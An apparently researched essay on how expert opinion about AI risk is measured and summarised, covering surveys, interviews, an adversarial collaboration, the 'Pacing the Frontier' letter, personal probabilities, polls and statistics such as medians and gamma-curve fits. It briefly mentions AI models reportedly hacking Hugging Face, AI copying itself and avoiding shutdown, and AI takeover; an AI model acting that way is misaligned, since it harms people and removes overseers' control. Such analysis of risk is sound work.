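Because "or" joins the conditions for "catastrophic", the easiest one to meet has the most effect on an expert's estimate. Suppose an expert on cyberattacks sees a 1% chance of a million deaths, a 15% chance of $100 billion in losses and a 5% chance of continental infrastructure collapse. Her total for "catastrophic" should be between 15% and 21%, depending on how much these outcomes overlap. A newspaper that reported this total as the chance of a million deaths would overstate that chance at least fifteenfold.

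The two thresholds in the summary are also far apart in seriousness. Setting a million deaths beside $100 billion values each life at $100,000, and few governments would accept so low a figure. On the scale for physical harm, 900,000 deaths would be only "severe", one level below a loss of $100 billion on the financial scale. (Such a disaster would probably cost more than $100 billion as well, and so reach the top level anyway.)

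A catastrophe in this sense might not be a single event. One expert on discrimination wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year, even with pragmatic measures. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion. If experts added up losses this way, biased software for hiring and lending could count as "catastrophic".

The team had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion, after people who tested the questionnaire pointed out that some risks may already cause more damage than that. The change left the scale with no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

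Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak check, because estimates of 20% and 2% would count as consistent. They also note that tournament forecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of only 0.01% to 0.35%, but those forecasts were for an event that kills about 800 million people. Separate questions about deaths and money would have made the comparison much easier.

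### What interviews add

Interviews can reveal that an academic avoids discussing an intelligence explosion at work, which a questionnaire about her views would miss. In the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, one doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier company said that managers there, by contrast, encourage such discussions, and suggested that academics fear losing funding.

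These accounts may help explain why the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. If academics risk their reputations by taking the idea seriously, some may not have thought about it much. Participants also pointed out that believers are more likely to join frontier companies, and that these companies have a reason to impress investors.

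The division had exceptions, including one professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and one company researcher who expected change to be gradual. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the 25 interviews, but only two people clearly rejected the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively.

Interviews can also show that a question has more than one part. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A single survey question about when AI will "do research" would combine these abilities.

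In the best-known result, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, mainly because they thought it would speed up other dangers. Such a risk is hard to fit into a list like the one in the Delphi study, where experts rate risks separately.

The result of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looking for those who had written papers on self-improving AI, contributed to related conference workshops, or been recommended by participants or professional contacts. Researchers who had never considered the subject were therefore unlikely to be invited. Before the interviewer asked how worried they were, participants had discussed an intelligence explosion and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is automated within a year. Even a random sample of 25 with the same result would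 be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 59% to 93%.

Counts of themes are less reliable still, because people don't mention everything they believe. Eleven people named limited computing power as an obstacle, but the other 14 might have agreed if asked. The counts also depend on who classifies the answers. Field devised the themes alone, and the team used Claude, an AI model, to sort participants' positions for the charts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use, but the detailed analysis counts ten as expecting this, six as giving mixed answers and four as expecting public release, and leaves out five with no clear view.

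### A debate between the worried and the unworried

Interviewers collect people's reasons but don't find out whether those reasons would persuade anyone else. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute recruited the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

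Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Unlike ESPAI's extinction question, this definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI.

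| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

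The groups' estimates barely changed, and the debate only partly explained the small shift among the concerned participants. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Small changes in belief are common in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had collaborated with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

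Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates most. These answers would usually be known by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative crux. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these average 25%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent.

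One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of their disagreement therefore concerned what would happen later. They differed over when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

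The institute also traces the disagreement to broader assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary offers another explanation for that trust, which is that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. The two groups would have to debate an unrelated subject to show whether they reason differently in general.

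The groups agreed more closely about the next 1,000 years, but that question covered a longer period and more outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Their similar totals therefore do not show that sceptics consider eventual extinction about as likely as the concerned group does.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence, but it could also be deference. The same uncertainty makes it hard to interpret agreement in a Delphi study.

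### Weighting experts by test questions

The averages in the Delphi study and the medians in the debate give every participant equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. All the experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

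If an expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true values will fall between their low and high figures, half of them on each side of the middle one. Suppose that, out of ten true values, two fall outside Priya's ranges and six fall outside Ben's, split evenly above and below. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is about 0.83 for Priya and 0.002 for Ben. The method multiplies this score by one for precision, so that experts can't gain weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. But precision scores usually differ much less than calibration scores, so Ben would have almost no influence on the result.

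A volcanologist can answer test questions about past eruptions that resemble the one she is asked to forecast, but good equivalents for advanced AI are scarce. Experts may remember past benchmark results, and questions about future results mainly test how well they forecast software. There are no past AI takeovers to ask about. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk. Weighting experts by their accuracy on such questions could therefore make an extinction estimate depend largely on a few people's answers, with little evidence that they judge extinction risk better than the rest.

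## Open letters, personal probabilities and informal polls

Nobody knows how many people read an open letter and decided not to sign it, or why, whereas the organisers of a survey know how many people they invited and how many didn't reply. Probabilities of catastrophe that experts announce on social media have the same problem, because experts who stay silent leave no record. A thousand signatures show that at least a thousand people were willing to support a text, and who they are, but not how common that support is among their colleagues.

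The list of signatures on an open letter doesn't show how many people chose not to sign. If 500 of a company's 5,000 staff signed a letter, the published list would look the same whether only 600 had seen it and 83% of them signed, or all 5,000 had seen it and 90% declined. Those who declined would not all oppose the letter, because some would agree with it but dislike one sentence, worry about their jobs or never sign anything.

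### What the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a joint statement on the speed of AI development, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signers came from nearly a dozen firms.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control, and they think competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request is for the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development.

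The letter asks for the means to slow AI development, but it does not ask for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes this clear, but other reports do not. ABC7 San Francisco's headline was *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* said that "over 1,250 AI researchers" had begged the government to slow AI development, but the signers also included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

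Some signers wanted a slowdown, and others had doubts about one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI commented that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing done without proper care could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Only 70 of the signers at launch left public comments, so it is unclear how many of the rest shared each view.

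A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. But in an interview published the same day, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Meta's chief scientist signed, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed such ideas. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports his argument that preaching AI doom and centralising control were themselves more dangerous.

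### Signatures and staff numbers

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on launch day and counted 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employees made up 533 of the total, or 47%. That evening Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with the number of employees on LinkedIn, a networking site. The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces his figures:

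| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the website for each company's name, which could count some people twice. The Google staff figure appears to cover only DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, but the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, so DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%.

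The shares also can't show that Anthropic's staff are five times as concerned as DeepMind's. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, and the company publicly endorsed the statement, so its staff knew that signing was safe and may have felt some pressure to sign. The 267 anonymous signatures suggest that many supporters worried about being identified, and others with the same worry may not have signed.

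The statement is better evidence of what particular people think than of how common their view is. Zvi observes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, who know a great deal about how close their companies are to automating research. To find out how common their view is, organisers would have to send the text to every employee, or a random sample, and let them anonymously agree, disagree or express no opinion.

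The number of signatures also needs a date. The statement's website later showed 1,171, Zvi gives 1,224 a day after the launch, and Willison, a technology blogger, gives 1,324. Later signers may already have agreed with the statement and only just heard about it, so the increase does not mean that anyone changed their mind.

### Asking for less to gain more signatures

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who put the risk at 1% or at 90% can sign it sincerely, even if they disagree about the cause or what governments should do. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

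An open letter from the same year called for a six-month pause in AI development. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported it, but that Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did. The two lists of signatories suggest that company leaders were willing to acknowledge a risk of extinction but not to accept restrictions on their work, although they may have had other objections to the pause letter.

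The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" faced the same choice. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that the statement plays down the danger. He thinks readers can take its phrase "address emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signers have in mind AI replacing humanity. Zvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it, arguing that a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signers. If he is right, the signatures are strong evidence that the signers support the request but weak evidence of what they fear.

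A poll can ask people about the text of an open letter and count those who disagree as well as those who agree. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 US voters on the extinction statement, and 70% agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. Polls have their own sampling problems, but they can show that most of a group does not endorse the statement, which the original list of signatures could not.

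### Personal probabilities

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), publicly agreed and put his own probability at ">10% within the next decade". Both men had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but their signatures did not show that they held these views.

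That week Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". These remarks are consistent, because an estimate is not unreasonable if a sensible person could hold it, and Hinton might say the same of 3% or 30%. Listing his view as "Hinton: 10%" would turn a cautious judgement about a number into a forecast. His judgement may also not be independent of Hubinger's figure, since he spoke while Hubinger's claim was in the news.

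IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gathers several such statements. They make different claims, as this table shows, although the article calls them "different numbers on the same claim". The last row comes from Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

| Person | Probability | Event | Period | Condition |
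|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Civilisational catastrophe | None stated | None stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Near certainty | Everyone dies | None stated | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
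| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | The "very near term" | None stated |

One person could give very different answers to these questions without changing her mind. Suppose Farah thinks there is a 40% chance that companies will build superhuman AI within ten years, and an 80% chance that they will ever do so. If they do, she sees a 25% chance that it will kill everyone soon afterwards. Her probability of extinction is then 10% within about a decade, 20% with no time limit and 25% if superhuman AI is built. If she also sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation but leaves survivors, she could report 30% for either outcome. Someone who saw these four figures attributed to four different people would think they disagreed. The average of the four figures, about 21%, would not be her probability of any of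 these events.

Outspoken people are overrepresented in lists of personal probabilities. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% has little reason to resign over it, and journalists have little reason to interview her if she stays. Field describes how the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with insults such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", which may put off people with moderate views. Experts who think that nobody can give a meaningful number do not appear in the lists, even when they are very worried.

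Some experts publicly reject these figures. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, calls them gut feelings. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He still thinks the danger calls for caution, so someone can doubt the numbers without thinking the risk is small. Bengio has warned that AI developers are "playing Russian roulette with humanity", but that does not mean he estimates the risk at one in six.

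Insiders also make claims about what their colleagues believe. Coxon's "could" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But in ESPAI's 2023 survey of published researchers, those with at least 20 years in their field were less likely than respondents overall to give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. Both could be true, because Marks was describing colleagues and ESPAI surveyed a much wider field. An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff would be better evidence of their views than either.

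### An audience at Harvard

The people in the Harvard study also chose to take part, but the organisers questioned them twice, so they could at least measure changes in their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk that Soares gave in March 2026 about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after.

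After the event, the median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Even the earlier range was far above ESPAI's median of 5% in 2023. The study's abstract reports a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range, but 54 of the 89 participants chose the same range again. Another 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

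The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though Kestin and Soares point out that ten people are too few to support a conclusion. Before the event, familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to people's estimates, so the high starting figures did not come mainly from newcomers.

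Kestin and Soares list reasons for caution besides self-selection. Many people at the talk did not complete both questionnaires. Participants may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk after hearing the speaker argue for it, even though their answers were anonymous. The question also included the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. ESPAI's question has no such assumption, which may explain some of the gap between the two medians.

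The study had no comparison group and no follow-up, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments or how long it lasted. It also covered a single event, and its researchers were the event's speaker and moderator. A fairer test would randomly assign people to hear the case for extinction risk, the case against it or an unrelated talk, then question them again a month later.

### The Cybernews poll

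In its October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, Cybernews also asked what should happen to the pace of frontier AI development. Playtech reports that 39.2% wanted to slow it down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. In its headline, Playtech writes that almost 40% of researchers want a slowdown. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) writes that more than half favour "slowing or stopping" development.

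Both statements very probably describe the same poll. The first counts only people who chose "slow down", and the second adds those who wanted a pause, for a total of 54.9%. Either grouping is legitimate if the report explains it, though "stopping" sounds more permanent than a temporary pause. The percentages imply that 102 people answered this question, with 40 choosing to slow down, 16 to pause and 26 to keep the pace.

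Even if Cybernews had drawn names at random, a sample of 102 people would give only a rough estimate. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. For 54.9% of 102 people, the margin is about 9.7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. The poll therefore could not establish that more than half of researchers favoured slowing or pausing. Regional results would be even less precise. For North America, with only about 22 respondents, the margin would be up to 21 points.

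A larger sample narrows the margin of error, but only slowly. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on a public poll in September 2026, gives a margin of 2.2 points for samples of more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Those samples were about 20 times the size of the Cybernews sample, but their margin was only about four and a half times smaller.

These margins of error account only for random sampling error, not for bias in who was invited or who replied. Playtech reports that the respondents had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints, but doesn't give a response rate or explain how they were selected.

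In ESPAI's December 2024 round, 34% of respondents preferred a slower pace. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain why the Cybernews figure, 54.9%, is so much higher. Researchers may have become more cautious after the security incidents of 2026, but the two studies also used different recruitment methods and questions. ESPAI respondents chose the pace that would make them most hopeful for humanity, whereas Cybernews respondents said what developers should do.

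## Summarising wide disagreement

When experts' answers range from almost nothing to near certainty, a single figure for the group depends heavily on the method of calculation. Suppose ten researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. A reporter could accurately give their average as 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

### Four summaries of ten estimates

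The median is 5%, because the two middle answers, the fifth and sixth, are both 5%. It shows what a researcher in the middle of the group thinks, however far the other answers are from 5%.

The mean is 16.4%, which is the total of 164.1 divided by ten. It suits a minister who has to act, trusts all ten researchers equally and knows nothing else about the risk. If she picked one of them at random and adopted that person's estimate, her overall chance of a catastrophe would be 16.4%. But the two highest estimates account for 120 of the 164.1 points, so the mean mostly reflects those two.

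The geometric mean of odds, a less familiar summary, uses the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the ten researchers' odds together gives about 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. The tenth root of that is 0.057, and converting that back to a probability (0.057 ÷ 1.057) gives about 5.4%. The result is the group's centre if proportional differences matter, so that a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts about as much as a drop from 10% to 1%.

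The ordinary mean changes little when a low forecast becomes much lower. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares two pairs of forecasts. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This greater sensitivity is an advantage only if the person who says 0.1% has good grounds for such confidence. If she is overconfident, the method gives her too much influence. A single answer of 0% would bring the whole group's result down to zero.

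One remedy is to limit extreme answers before combining them. Raising every estimate below 10% in the group of ten to 10% increases the geometric mean of odds from 5.4% to 16.9%, close to the ordinary mean. When Adamczewski limited all probabilities in the ESPAI date forecasts to between 10% and 90%, the two means were also close. He considers this a severe limit, since half of the respondents were asked when a milestone would be 10% and 90% likely.

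The last summary is a share, such as the 40% of researchers (four of the ten) who put the risk at 10% or more. A share shows how common a given level of concern is, but it depends on the threshold and its exact wording. For example, only 30% put the risk at *more than* 10%. In their paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues use "at least" in some places and "greater than" in another for the same results, which could matter because many respondents answer exactly 10%.

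The next table shows how each summary responds when one researcher changes her mind:

| Summary | Original answers | If 0.1% becomes 0.001% | If 70% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.4% | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.4% | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

### From three points to one date

ESPAI's dates need an extra step because each respondent gives three points on a curve instead of one number. For example, the median answers in 2023 among people given fixed probabilities were a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To fill in the other years, the organisers fit a gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times. It makes the chance of arrival around year *t* proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape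 of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis.

A computer looks for the values of *k* and *θ* that minimise the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the respondent's three points. In this example, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years fit well, giving a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 88% within 50.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, so it fits some answers poorly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the chance that it would not happen by then from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski estimates that the method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly.

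Next, the organisers average everyone's probabilities for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. This is different from finding each person's own 50% year and taking the median, as three invented researchers show:

| Researcher | Year by which she gives HLMI a 50% chance | Chance she gives HLMI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2035 | 90% |
| Paula | 2060 | 40% |
| Rosa | 2100 | 20% |
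| Mean | 2065 | 50% |

ESPAI's method gives 2050, because that is when the average probability reaches 50%. The median of the three years is 2060, and their mean is 2065. Averaging the curves gives the earliest year here because Nadia is almost certain that HLMI will exist by 2050, and Rosa still gives it a fair chance.

An averaged curve can reach 50% earlier or later than the median answer. In 2023 the averaged curve for people given fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years, although their median answer was 20 years. In 2016 the averaged curve for full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 50% twenty years later than the median answer. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 "the median" for HLMI, which could lead readers to think that half of the researchers named an earlier year, but 2047 is the year in which an averaged curve reaches 50%.

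Averaging the years works worst, because a forecast date can't be earlier than today but has no upper limit. Among people in 2023 who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years, which a few enormous answers must have produced.

### What the reanalysis changed

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data in December 2024. Weinstein-Raun (2024) announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that it "introduces several improvements". Adamczewski is confident about some of his changes and very unsure about one.

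He first replaced the gamma distribution with curves he designed to pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. He also tried other standard formulas, and a measure of error that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily. None of these changes moved the group's curve much. The badly fitted answers evidently matter little once the organisers average them with hundreds of better-fitted ones, so the choice of the gamma distribution is not a serious reason to doubt ESPAI's dates.

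The method of combining people's forecasts matters more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The combined forecast then reaches 50% in the same year as the median of the individual 50% years. In the example above, Paula's probability is the middle one in 2060, and it is 50%, so both methods give 2060. He chose the median for this convenience and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

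For HLMI or FAOL alone, using the median instead of the mean hardly changes the year in which the forecast reaches 50%, but it does change the years for lower and higher probabilities. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. In the early years, a few respondents who expect HLMI very soon raise the mean, and in later years a few who doubt it will ever come lower it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme these respondents' answers are, so it makes the group look more certain.

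Adamczewski also merged the answers about tasks (HLMI) and jobs (FAOL), giving the two questions equal weight. The combined results look like this:

| Questions and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

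(The FAOL date in the second row is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

He argues for merging HLMI and FAOL because their definitions are nearly equivalent and people will quote one date anyway, usually the earlier one. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

A merged date makes it harder to pick whichever result one likes, but 2073 doesn't correspond to any question respondents were asked, and it falls between two results more than 60 years apart. If respondents took "every task" and "every occupation" to mean different things, the merged date describes neither. Adamczewski acknowledges that someone could say expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". He replies that ESPAI's organisers already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, which also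 give very different dates.

AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. Even if it also adopted his median method, that would probably explain little of the change in the HLMI date from 2047 to 2042, since both methods give similar years for a 50% chance of HLMI.

### Two camps and a date in the middle

Suppose 100 researchers forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Fifty expect it in 2030 and fifty in 2100, and each is sure to within a few years. The mean of their dates is 2065, and so is the median, if it is taken as usual to be halfway between the two middle answers. None of the researchers expects human-level AI to arrive in or near 2065.

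The median is also unstable in such a group. If one person moves from the later camp to the earlier one, it drops from 2065 to 2030, and if one moves the other way, it rises to 2100. A news report could then say that experts had changed their forecast by 35 years, although only one of the 100 had changed theirs.

A government that planned for 2065 would be unprepared if the first camp was right, and might spend money decades too early if the second was. Publishing both dates and the size of each camp would help the government more.

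Adamczewski found a similar, though less tidy, split in real answers about FAOL. When he plotted the probabilities respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, many were near 0% and many near 100%, with fewer in between. He found no such split for HLMI. Part of the FAOL split may come from pooling the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Plotting the two sets separately would show whether the researchers really form two camps.

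### Disagreement and uncertainty

In a second hypothetical group, all 100 researchers agree that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving around 2030 and a 50% chance of taking until about 2100, perhaps because they think the timing depends on whether one method works.

The averaged curve for this group is the same as for the two camps. It rises to 50% around 2030, stays flat for decades, then rises to 100% around 2100. A reader who sees only the curve can't tell whether the group's members disagree with each other or all share the same uncertainty.

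The difference affects what to do next. At least half of the researchers in the split group are badly wrong, so it would make sense to ask both camps for their reasons and see which one forecasts nearer events better. The united group has no opposing camps to compare, so only research on the method itself would help.

Organisers can separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty if they keep everyone's full forecast. The variance (a measure of spread) of a pooled forecast is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their mean dates. Suppose each person's forecast in the split group has a standard deviation of 5 years, and so a variance of 25. The camps' mean dates are 35 years either side of 2065, which adds 35², or 1,225. Disagreement therefore accounts for 98% of the total variance of 1,250, compared with none in the united group.

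*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies this method to the questions on which members could express their uncertainty. It attributes 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Among the public, disagreement accounted for 63% and uncertainty for 37%.

One of these questions was about what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2030. The median expert's forecast was 20%, with a 25% chance of less than 8% and a 25% chance of more than 35%. The middle half of experts' central forecasts ran from 10% to 40%. When the organisers pooled everyone's full forecasts, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from about 7% to 46%. This range is wider than the other two because it reflects both the typical expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

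Respondents may not realise how much their views differ from their colleagues'. In 2023 ESPAI's organisers asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Grace and colleagues report that 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". But when a separate group estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% put it at 4% or less and another 15% put it at 75% or more.

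### A median with a condition attached

LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a median date of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute headed the result "Most experts expect “AGI” before 2100, with a median forecast" of 2050, which leaves out the assumption.

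Consider one person who holds both beliefs. Her overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The institute's other conditional figures extend the calculation:

| Year | Chance by then, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall chance must pass 50% at some point between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those years puts the crossing at about 2057 or 2058. If she had given less than a 50% chance of agreement before 2100, she would have no overall median date in the century, however early her conditional date was.

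This works exactly for one person but only roughly for a panel, because the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the middle on the other. Take three people:

| Person | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sana | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Viktor | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Wen | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 16%. Other combinations of answers would make the product too low. The product is exact if people who think AGI more likely always expect it sooner, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. Experts' beliefs may well be related in this way, but the published medians don't show how closely. The organisers could calculate the median overall chance directly by multiplying each member's two answers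 and taking the median of the results.

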